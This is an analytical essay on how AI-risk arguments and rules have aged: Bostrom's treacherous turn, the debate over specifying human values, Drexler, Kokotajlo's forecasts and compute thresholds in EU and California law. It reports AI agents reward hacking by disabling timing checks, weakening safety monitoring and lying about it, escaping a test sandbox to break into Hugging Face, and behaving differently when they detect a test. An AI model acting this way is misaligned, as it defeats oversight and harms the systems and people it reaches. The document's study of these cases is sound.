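Weidinger and colleagues wrote that developers struggle to identify who might suffer discrimination when nobody has yet chosen an application for the model, a problem that later troubled New York's bias audits. They also distinguished stereotypes visible in a single answer from those that appear only across many. One story with a male villain is fine, for example, but there may be a problem if the model never writes a female villain. Nghiem and colleagues found the unstable CV summaries described earlier in a similar way, by comparing many outputs.

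The information hazards included models that repeat private data from their training text. The Korean case, which led to a lawsuit and a fine, was already a documented harm. In June 2026, by contrast, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, as Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. Filtering private details out of the training data, one of the remedies Weidinger and colleagues discussed, does not stop an agent from obtaining them elsewhere.

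Weidinger and colleagues' account of misinformation has lasted best. They argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it. This warning becomes more useful as models improve. They singled out law and medicine as areas of concern, and the invented cases that New York lawyers later cited are the kind of harm they meant. Weidinger and colleagues also expected that making models larger would not by itself eliminate false statements. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so on 4%. This difference suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how often their models guess.

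Weidinger and colleagues anticipated all four malicious uses, and criminals have since tried at least some of them. The state-backed hackers whom OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted match the prediction about cyberattacks. The prediction about disinformation fits less well, because the paper covered text and deliberately left out models that combine language with images, while much of the concern in the American elections of 2026 was about video. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it, according to Fortune.

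Weidinger and colleagues underestimated the harm that could come to a person who confides in a chatbot. They foresaw companionship chatbots, misplaced trust and requests for therapy, but the psychological harm they named was disappointment when the chatbot proved unsuitable. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that months of conversation with ChatGPT had contributed to it. The allegation is not a court finding, but the case shows how much more serious this risk could be. Weidinger and colleagues had noted that there was little research on how people interact with powerful language systems.

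They expected automation to eliminate some jobs but thought mass unemployment unlikely in the short to medium term. The mixed evidence on young workers is consistent with that. They also cited a US government projection that demand for translators would grow rapidly, partly because translation software was limited, but demand for translation on freelance platforms has fallen sharply. They warned that a model could imitate an author closely enough to take the author's customers without infringing copyright, which describes the position of many freelance writers reasonably well.

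Weidinger and colleagues made some omissions deliberately and explained them. They excluded most harms from training, such as the working conditions of people who label data, and only briefly mentioned the legal dispute over copying protected works. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

They also excluded risks from abilities they thought were several years away. This kept the list close to the evidence and made sense for a document they expected to update, but it left out models that act on their own. In all four of their malicious uses, a person decides to cause harm and uses a model to help. No criminal customer asked the two OpenAI models to break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's old method of reviewing each application before launch would not have stopped the models.

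## Safety arguments about an isolated machine with a programmed goal

Since about 2000, other writers had been thinking about machines that act on their own, which Weidinger and colleagues left out. They asked what would happen if somebody built a system far more intelligent than people and gave it a slightly wrong goal. They meant their arguments to cover any sufficiently capable system, so the arguments ought to outlast a rule about CV-scoring software. But they still had to imagine how people would build and release the system, and few imagined a chatbot.

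### Bostrom's argument and the cleaning robot

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), set out the best-known version. He imagined a "seed" AI, a program of modest ability that can improve its own design, and asked how its makers could arrange things so that people survive the rapid growth in intelligence that follows. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal.
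2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve if someone switches the machine off. A capable machine therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist interference, whatever its goal.
3. A machine that improves itself quickly might overtake everyone else before they can respond.
4. If its goal is wrong by then, nobody can correct it.

Bostrom called one way of getting the goal wrong "perverse instantiation", in which a machine does what its makers asked in a way they never wanted. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace's reading guide to his book, gives the example of people who ask an AI to make them smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles instead of making them happy. John Danaher, who summarised the book for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, explained that even a minor error could be catastrophic because the machine would have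 so much power to act on it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the subject closer to the machine learning of the day. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. The paper's main example is a robot that cleans an office and learns by reward, a number that training tries to increase. It illustrates five problems:

| Problem | What the robot might do |
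|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster than going round it |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Costly supervision | Throw away a phone with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask a person about every object |
| Unsafe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Clean an office with methods that are safe only on a factory floor |

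None of these problems depends on the robot having a body. An agent that deletes the wrong files while tidying a disk also causes a side effect.

### How the assumptions compare with language models

Bostrom assumed that the makers would have to specify a goal in a form the machine could use. He didn't expect them to type "make people happy" and get what they wanted. A definition of happiness would ultimately have to be expressed in mathematical operations and memory addresses, so he thought writing one by hand was hopeless and looked for ways for a machine to learn human values.

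Not everyone in the field expected a neatly programmed machine. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a speaker from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrow programs. MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, worked on cleaner designs partly because nobody would have built such a kluge with safety in mind.

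The OECD acknowledged when it revised its definition of AI that nobody programs a chatbot's objectives explicitly. Some developers describe in ordinary English how the model should behave and train it on the description. But whatever the model ends up pursuing results from all its training, and the developers can't look it up in the code. The assumption that programmers write the goal therefore failed, but there is still a difference between what developers want and what they get.

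The assumption that AI systems learn by reward was false of GPT-3 in 2020 but is largely true of the agents of 2026. A robot that learns only by reward can't know that a phone is worth more than a sweet wrapper until somebody penalises it for throwing a phone away. GPT-3 learned without any reward, from text that included a lot about phones. Developers have since gone back to using rewards to train agents by trial and error.

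Bostrom also thought that if progress became fast enough, a single project would probably pull ahead of all the others, perhaps in secret, though he gave a chapter to worlds with many competing AIs. So far several companies have stayed within months of one another, and some publish their models' weights. The public has used a long series of weaker models before each stronger one, so outsiders could study many failures while they were still minor. The question is still open, because Bostrom's case for a single winner relied on very fast self-improvement, and AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies.

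Some people in the field doubted these arguments before ChatGPT. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, supported work on AI safety. But in an interview that the institute summarised in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he argued that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given that they had motivated millions of dollars in donations and many career changes.

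### Isolation as a safety plan

An obvious precaution, which researchers call boxing, is to keep a new system cut off from the world, watch how it behaves, and let it out only once it seems safe. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, played a boxed AI in text conversations with two volunteers to test whether such a system could persuade people to release it. Both volunteers let him out, though they had been sure they wouldn't.

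Bostrom objected that good behaviour in the box is weak evidence that a machine is safe. A machine with the wrong goal, if it understood its situation, would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. He called this change the treacherous turn, and it makes the test least reliable for the machines that most need testing.

Supporters and critics of boxing both assumed that a machine would first be isolated and that someone would then make a single decision to let it out. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, but within days of the release it announced plug-ins that would let the model browse the web. Since then, companies have routinely connected each new model to the internet, customers' files and other software, because an isolated assistant is of little use. Instead of isolation, they rely on monitoring, filters and the power to withdraw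 a hosted model. Developers also use new models to work on their own code before releasing them to the public, so a model may be acting in the world well before anyone decides to release it.

Developers still use isolation for dangerous tests. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from such a test environment, which supports the old doubts about how well isolation can contain an AI. Bostrom's worry about tests has also become a practical problem. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in the two, which would make the test results misleading even if the model had no hidden plan.

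### The dispute over human values

Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* started a debate about whether language models had refuted part of the older case for worrying about AI. The essay is about value specification, which means producing a function that assigns any outcome a value closely matching ordinary human judgment. Barnett observed that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to moral questions and mostly does what people mean, even when their words are imprecise, so one could ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the function. He concluded that specifying human values is easier than MIRI had claimed, and that its researchers should now expect AI to be somewhat easier to make safe.

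Barnett claimed that MIRI had thought it would be hard both to specify what people value and to get a machine to pursue it. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligent machine to misunderstand people. Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that the difficulty had always been getting a system to pursue what people value. In their view, a better understanding of values helps about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine.

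Much of the dispute concerns a story in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which your mother is trapped in a burning building and you have a device that makes a chosen outcome more likely. The device doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and ask for as much distance as possible between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

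The device has no mind, so the story can't be evidence that he expected an intelligent machine to misunderstand the wish. He made the same point in a note added in 2024, and explained that the story is about how much information human values contain. The amount matters because someone has to put all of that information into the goal the machine pursues.

Other old texts support the reply. Bostrom wrote of his own example, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." In its 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI warned that building a system "intelligent enough to figure out the intended goals" would not be enough, because its builders would also have to make it pursue those goals. Anyone who thinks MIRI expected a clever machine to be bad at understanding people has misread its work.

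But Barnett had said this himself, and the texts give more support to the claim he actually made. In 2016 MIRI's Nate Soares wrote, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." He assumed that the model already existed and still expected it to be hard to extract values from it. In a talk the next year, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. He said the critical work was both designing a process that learns values and connecting it correctly to the part of the machine that acts. So MIRI did treat specification as a hard problem in its own right, alongside the problem of motivation.

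MIRI's researchers were also surprised by the order in which abilities arrived. In 2010 someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and he answered, "Well said." Bensinger later acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted language skills like GPT-3's so early, before AI could match people at science in general. Bostrom had argued that makers could not wait for a machine to understand their intentions, because by then it would resist any change to its goals. That reasoning assumes that understanding comes late. A developer today can start with a model that already understands the instructions and then train its behaviour, which makes one part of the old problem easier.

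How much easier the problem becomes depends on whether developers can build a good judge of outcomes into a machine's motives. Bensinger objected that a program could also telephone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody would call this progress. Others in the discussion replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can share the machine's knowledge and keep up with it. Their reply has practical support, since Anthropic showed in 2022 that one model can judge another's answers against written principles and that developers can train on those judgments.

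A more technical objection, which is harder to answer, is that better understanding alone might not make a system more likely to adopt human values over an unwanted goal. Training tends to find simple solutions, and a system that knows more about the world needs less extra information to specify any goal, good or bad. Suppose each additional bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training produces it. If a weak system needs 1,000 bits for human values and 992 for some unwanted goal, the unwanted goal is $2^{8} = 256$ times as likely. If a strong system needs only 20 and 12 bits, the ratio is still 256, even though human values have become far easier to describe. Nobody knows the real numbers, and further training may favour the wanted goal directly.

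Barnett is right that specifying a goal has become easier for ordinary requests, but his critics are right that this was never the whole problem. It is still disputed whether a model's judgment stays reliable when another system searches hard for outcomes that the model will approve.

### Systems that exploit their objectives

There is better evidence on a related prediction, that systems will find flaws in whatever measure their makers reward. This prediction did not depend on programmed goals or isolation, and it has held up well.

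METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%, on one set of research engineering tasks. In one run, o3 had to write a faster program, but it searched the scoring software for the correct answer, returned that, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. This closely resembles the behaviour of the cleaning robot that switches off its own camera.

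On a broader set of tasks, o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). METR thought one likely reason for the difference was that the model could see the scoring code in the first set. The low rate fits Barnett's observation that models usually do what people mean, but the high rate in the first set shows how much this can depend on the setting. When METR asked o3, after it had cheated, whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no in all ten trials. The model could identify what the user wanted but had done something else. Yudkowsky and Bensinger had insisted on this distinction between understanding people's intentions and acting on them, though they feared far more serious cases.

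Similar problems have since appeared outside tests. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. ABC News reported on two later cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be a "benign" excess of persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

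The 19 cases resemble Bostrom's machine that removes an obstacle to its goal, but they are also consistent with an agent that has no aim beyond its current job and treats monitoring like any other software that gets in the way. They can't be used to estimate a rate, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and its agents do an enormous amount of work. They do count against one part of the older picture, since Bostrom was writing about failures that allow no second try, whereas OpenAI caught these and could change its systems afterwards. However, his argument concerns machines that people can no longer correct, and these agents have not reached that point.

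### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence* in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. He expected people to build a growing collection of AI services rather than a single machine of the kind Bostrom described. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some would help develop new services. Together they could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could do, including speeding up AI research, but none would need long-term goals of its own.

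Drexler's account of AI research has held up well so far. People at the leading companies still direct the models' work and join the pieces together, and no program has rewritten itself into a superintelligence in one burst. Drexler also expected machine learning to produce models that predict human approval, which could then guide other systems. These models are close to the function that Barnett described four years later, and developers now train chatbots in much this way.

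Drexler was wrong that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value. He argued that a set of specialised services could do the same work more safely. Customers turned out to want one model that drafts a contract, fixes a spreadsheet and then books a flight, and companies now compete to build agents that work alone for longer. His argument was a careful version of the single-task assumption, and it was reasonable in January 2019, when developers adapted even the best language models separately to each task.

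Drexler could fairly reply that a chatbot that answers a question and stops is more like a service than like Bostrom's agent. He also allowed for broadly capable systems that coordinate narrower ones, much as a language model now uses a search engine or a calculator. But his argument for safety relied on people choosing to keep tasks bounded, and he underestimated how much they would pay for AI that needs less supervision.

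### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo began *What 2026 looks like* (2021) with GPT-3 and asked what people would do with it. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. The essay appeared on 6 August 2021, more than a year after GPT-3, so he had much better evidence than Drexler.

Kokotajlo reviewed the results with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had already covered some of them.

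| Claim in the essay | Year given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue repays the cost of training within about a year | 2023 | Right for single models, though not for companies' total spending |
| The United States and China fight over chips | 2024 | Right, but export controls began in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases | 2024 | Wrong, since it grew worse |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Early: a system did well in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
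| Developers care less about size and more about letting models work longer | 2025 | Right |
| AI assistants do serious economic work | 2026 | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | Too low |
| AI propaganda splits the internet into ideological territories | 2026 | Mostly wrong |

The claim about letting models work longer is the most impressive. Kokotajlo described models that write notes to themselves, and groups of models that pass work to one another, which he called bureaucracies. Developers now call these chains of thought and agent frameworks. He told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was, going from predicting text to writing it, reasoning in it, and then acting.

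Kokotajlo wrongly predicted how developers would build agents. In his essay, they train language models on games, and the models learn to pursue goals by playing Diplomacy. Developers actually used programming, mathematics and web research. He said he should have done more calculations about the business side, because processing video games is expensive and would bring in little revenue.

*What 2026 looks like* also includes a minor example of a badly chosen objective. Developers reward a chatbot for long conversations, find that it stalls to prolong them, and adjust the reward. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users, and traced the flattery partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. Kokotajlo also expected researchers to set traps for AI systems and argue about what the confusing results meant. Collier agreed that this had happened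 often in 2025.

The failed forecast about propaganda is harder to assess than the one about chips. Kokotajlo imagined that models would learn to shift people's opinions from their reactions, and that each political camp would have its own email services and social networks. The separate networks did not develop as he described. The AI-made videos of the 2026 American elections are much cruder than the trained persuasion he imagined. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but acknowledged that subtle persuasion would be hard for outsiders to detect.

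In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo said that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over, and that readers who found the published part plausible may not have noticed where it was heading. Collier asked him how much his record should lead people to believe his newer forecasts of AI takeover. Kokotajlo answered that it should count for something, but that those forecasts involve more technological changes, so more can go wrong. Another reason for caution is that he was most accurate about what developers would do next with language models and least accurate about factories, markets and politics, all of which would affect whether an AI could take over.

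## Compute thresholds, a rule written after ChatGPT

Lawmakers who drafted rules after November 2022 could try a general-purpose model themselves, and they knew it might have no stated purpose. They still needed a way to identify the few models that could help with a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. Many chose a compute threshold, which triggers legal rules when the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model reaches a set level. The threshold uses training compute as a proxy for ability, which is harder to observe, and it works only while the two are correlated. The EU's 2021 proposal similarly used a provider's stated purpose as a proxy for actual use.

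### Why lawmakers count operations

Training a language model takes a vast number of multiplications and additions, which engineers call floating-point operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb, the total is six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens:

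$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23}$$

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 is about 30 times as high, and the main American one, 10^26, about 300 times.

Researchers had found that models get better at predicting text, by a fairly regular amount, as developers put more computing power and text into pretraining, the long first stage of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that this let regulators estimate roughly how capable a model would be before anyone trained it. Large training runs also needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators could watch a few rich companies and leave everyone else alone.

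Pretraining also accounted for 90 to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its threshold, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and contributors from Google DeepMind. Wang and colleagues attribute the choice of compute to a shortage of alternatives. Because a general-purpose model has such varied uses, they argue, lawmakers who regulate the model itself have little to rely on except technical properties such as compute, which are easy to define and measure but often poor proxies for harm.

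| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | 10^26, including later training | In force since January 2026 |

The American order was revoked, but later US bills often took a high threshold from it, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that California's law has in turn inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

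These thresholds work only if a model's capability closely follows its training compute and most of that compute is used in one large run. Otherwise, dangerous models will fall below the threshold.

### The same ability for fewer operations

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a model that took 10^25 operations in one year takes far fewer three years later:

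$$\frac{10^{25}}{6^3} = \frac{10^{25}}{216} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{22}$$

That is about a seventh of the compute used to train GPT-3. At the same rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need only 10^25 in about 15 months.

The three-year figure is probably too low. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Savings measured on large runs may therefore shrink when someone tries to train a model to the same ability with little compute. CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, estimates that the cost of training to a given level of capability falls more slowly, by about 1,000-fold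 in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. But even if the number of operations fell only fourfold a year, the 10^25 model would need about 1.6 × 10^23 after three years, still far below either threshold.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one user relayed a clarification that the count includes training after pretraining. Another pointed out that the strongest models could still have used more, because the claim covered only "most" models.

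California's law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, according to National Law Review, so releasing many of the Claude models would not trigger that duty. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has ever trained one model above the threshold. A rival whose only model was as capable as those Claude models, but trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold, would have no duties under the law.

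A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because companies keep spending more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU AI Act's threshold by the end of 2028, although legislators meant it to single out a small group.

Regulators who want to cover only the most advanced models have to raise the compute threshold as companies spend more on training, while those worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, have to lower it as training becomes more efficient. California's legislators chose the first aim when they wrote that the definition should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". But the law is about catastrophic risk, and a model that can help make a pathogen remains dangerous after a better model appears, unless people have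 used the better one to improve their defences.

American politicians are already arguing about where to set the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed US safety threshold of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he called it about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and thought it would burden small developers and so help the richest laboratories. His concern about small developers is reasonable. But Kaplan's statement, four days later, suggests that many leading models use fewer than 10^27 operations, so a threshold just below that figure would miss them.

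### What the count leaves out

Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI made from GPT-4o in this way. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

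Suppose a company has used 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining. If it uses another 10% of that on reinforcement learning, the total is 9.9 × 10^25, just below California's threshold, although the model may be much better at science. California's legislators did consider this stage. The definition quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it adds up operations as if each contributed equally to the result.

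Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's own models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Anthropic tested the models under differing conditions, so the three-point rise from Sonnet 3.5 to 3.6 may mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

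Some of the compute behind a model is used to train or run other models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to copy the outputs of a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. According to Epoch AI, regulators typically count only the compute used to train the student. Developers also have one model write training text for another. The EU counts the compute used to generate that text, but the 2023 US order did not.

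Training thresholds also exclude computing power used after training ends, such as when a user lets a model reason for longer or has it attempt a problem 100 times and keeps the best answer. Caputo thought that the AI Act's phrase about "cumulative compute" used for training would have to be read quite broadly to cover such methods.

Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its own capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, but the timing alone can't show how much they contributed.

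Caputo warned of a somewhat different failure, in which regulations would become less effective if companies had to find other ways to improve their models. He wrote in early 2025, when several prominent researchers thought that pretraining was running out of good text. Pretraining has not stalled since. According to Radar Digital, METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Caputo's conclusion still holds up better than his premise about text, because Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the low operation counts of recent Claude models, and a threshold set in operations does not account for better algorithms either.

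The EU's legislators have a fair excuse for missing reinforcement learning, because their law took effect in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first version of o1. They have less excuse for missing efficiency gains, which researchers had been measuring for years. California's legislators finished a year after o1's release and wrote a broader definition, but chose the same threshold as the 2023 order.

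### The case for keeping the line

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the fullest statement of the case for thresholds, recommends using them to detect models that might be risky, which developers would then have to report and test. The precautions a company must take would depend on the test results rather than on the amount of compute. Defenders of thresholds never expected the number to measure danger precisely. On this view, the serious error is to miss a dangerous model below the threshold, because it might never be examined, whereas a harmless model above the threshold only means some paperwork for its developer.

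To correct that error, the AI Act lets the European Commission decide that a model below the 10^25 threshold has the same high-impact capabilities and apply the strict duties to it. The Commission must also keep the criteria up to date. Caputo doubted that this would matter much in practice, because officials have to notice a model before they can designate it, and a definite number helps a busy office decide where to look. He therefore expected the threshold to have more influence than the word "presumption" suggests. The small size of the EU's model-evaluation unit makes his doubt more plausible.

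California's remedy is slower. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. A compute threshold does well on all three. A company has to plan its chips and electricity in advance, and an auditor can inspect the records afterwards. Testing a model's abilities might identify dangerous models more accurately, but developers can't do that until they have trained the model.

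Other substitutes also have faults. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and instead covers any developer that spends at least $100 million a year and has put at least $5 million into one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Efficiency gains lower the cost of a single model, just as they lower its compute. A company's total spending better indicates who can afford to work on the most advanced models, but it misses a small group that distils a copy of someone else's model.

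Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This would solve the efficiency problem, because loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the resources used. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone could push companies to do more of it, which has its own risks. He would combine tests of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI it already does. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal work would take part. These tests measure the danger more directly, but they are expensive, and for now regulators would depend heavily on the companies for access and expertise.

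The assumption behind the thresholds has failed for some of the models they need to cover, by the standard applied to the older texts. At least in the EU, it has done less damage than the single-task assumption did to the 2021 proposal, because the Commission can correct the threshold and apply the rules to a model below it. In 2021 it had no power to create duties for a model without a stated use. Compute also remains informative at the top end. Kaplan himself called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where companies spend the most.

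### Models that act

A well-placed threshold may still attach duties to the wrong thing. Caputo pointed out that the AI Act's rules on systemic risk cover "models". He thought the word was reasonable when legislators chose it, but a problem now that "systems" and "agents" may replace models as significant sources of risk. A model becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools and lets it do a job by itself. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, where access to tools and databases makes the model a far more capable programmer without further training, so the number of training operations stays the same.

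Other parts of the Act cover systems, but their strictest duties depend on the intended purpose. A small firm might build an agent on another company's model and sell it for "office tasks". Office tasks aren't on the high-risk list, so the firm would have few duties. The model's provider must evaluate the model if it poses systemic risk, but may not know that a customer will give the agent the payroll password. Neither company has a clear duty to test the model and payroll access together, though that combination could cause harm. Caputo noted that the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice were trying to close this gap. The provider can also reduce it by testing the model with the tools that customers commonly add.

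California's transparency report has a similar limit, since it is due when a developer deploys a model, and an agent can cause harm before that. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test. But the state also requires developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and to report critical safety incidents.

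After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents that had worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat security protocols. Collective action is a problem for any rule that assesses one model at a time, because several agents together may do what none of them did when tested alone.

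The resulting recommendations came out in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and development as well as after release, and state power to order an immediate shutdown. If legislators really applied the standards to all AI companies, the compute threshold would matter much less. Testing during development would also cover agents that no customer has used yet.

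The shutdown power also rests on a technological assumption, that the developer controls every copy of the model's weights. Like the kill switches the European Parliament wanted in 2017, it does not work on weights that a company has published or that an agent has copied elsewhere. California's proposal partly allows for this because companies would develop and verify their containment plans before an emergency, while they can still decide whether to publish the weights.

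## What the durable analyses had in common

Lawmakers who set compute thresholds had already seen ChatGPT and still relied on an assumption that soon weakened, so experiencing one surprise evidently isn't enough to make a text last. The table compares the eight cases in date order, using one text for each.

| Text | Assumption | Contrary evidence at the time? | What broke it | What survived | Time to repair |
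|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's job forecast, 2013 | Work that needs originality or persuasion is hard to automate | No | Language models | The difficulty of physical work in unpredictable places | 10 years |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Makers must specify a goal in a form the machine can use | No | Training on text and human feedback | The warning that good behaviour in a test may mislead | Disputed since 2023 |
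| European Parliament's robotics resolution, 2017 | The machines that matter have bodies | Some, in its own recitals | Hosted chatbots | Disclosure, and care over emotional attachment | 7 years, for product liability only |
| European Commission's AI Act proposal, April 2021 | A provider can state what each system is for | Yes | General-purpose models | The bans and the list of high-risk uses | 3 years |
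| WHO's health guidance, June 2021 | AI performs specific tasks | Yes | Patients who ask general chatbots | Six principles and the "grey zone" | 2 years 7 months |
| New York City's Local Law 144, late 2021 | Hiring software returns a score or a choice | Yes, but not in hiring | Chatbots that summarise CVs | The impact ratio, if applied to employers' decisions | None yet |
| Weidinger and colleagues' list of risks, December 2021 | A person is behind every malicious use | No | Agents that broke into systems on their own | Most of the 21 risks | None needed for most risks |
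| EU compute threshold, 2024 | Training compute tracks ability | Yes on cheaper training, no on reinforcement learning | Both developments | A signal of which models to examine first | None yet, but the Commission can add single models |

Part of the analysis in every row of the table held up, so comparing parts of these texts is more useful than sorting whole texts into successes and failures.

### Rules about harms and decisions

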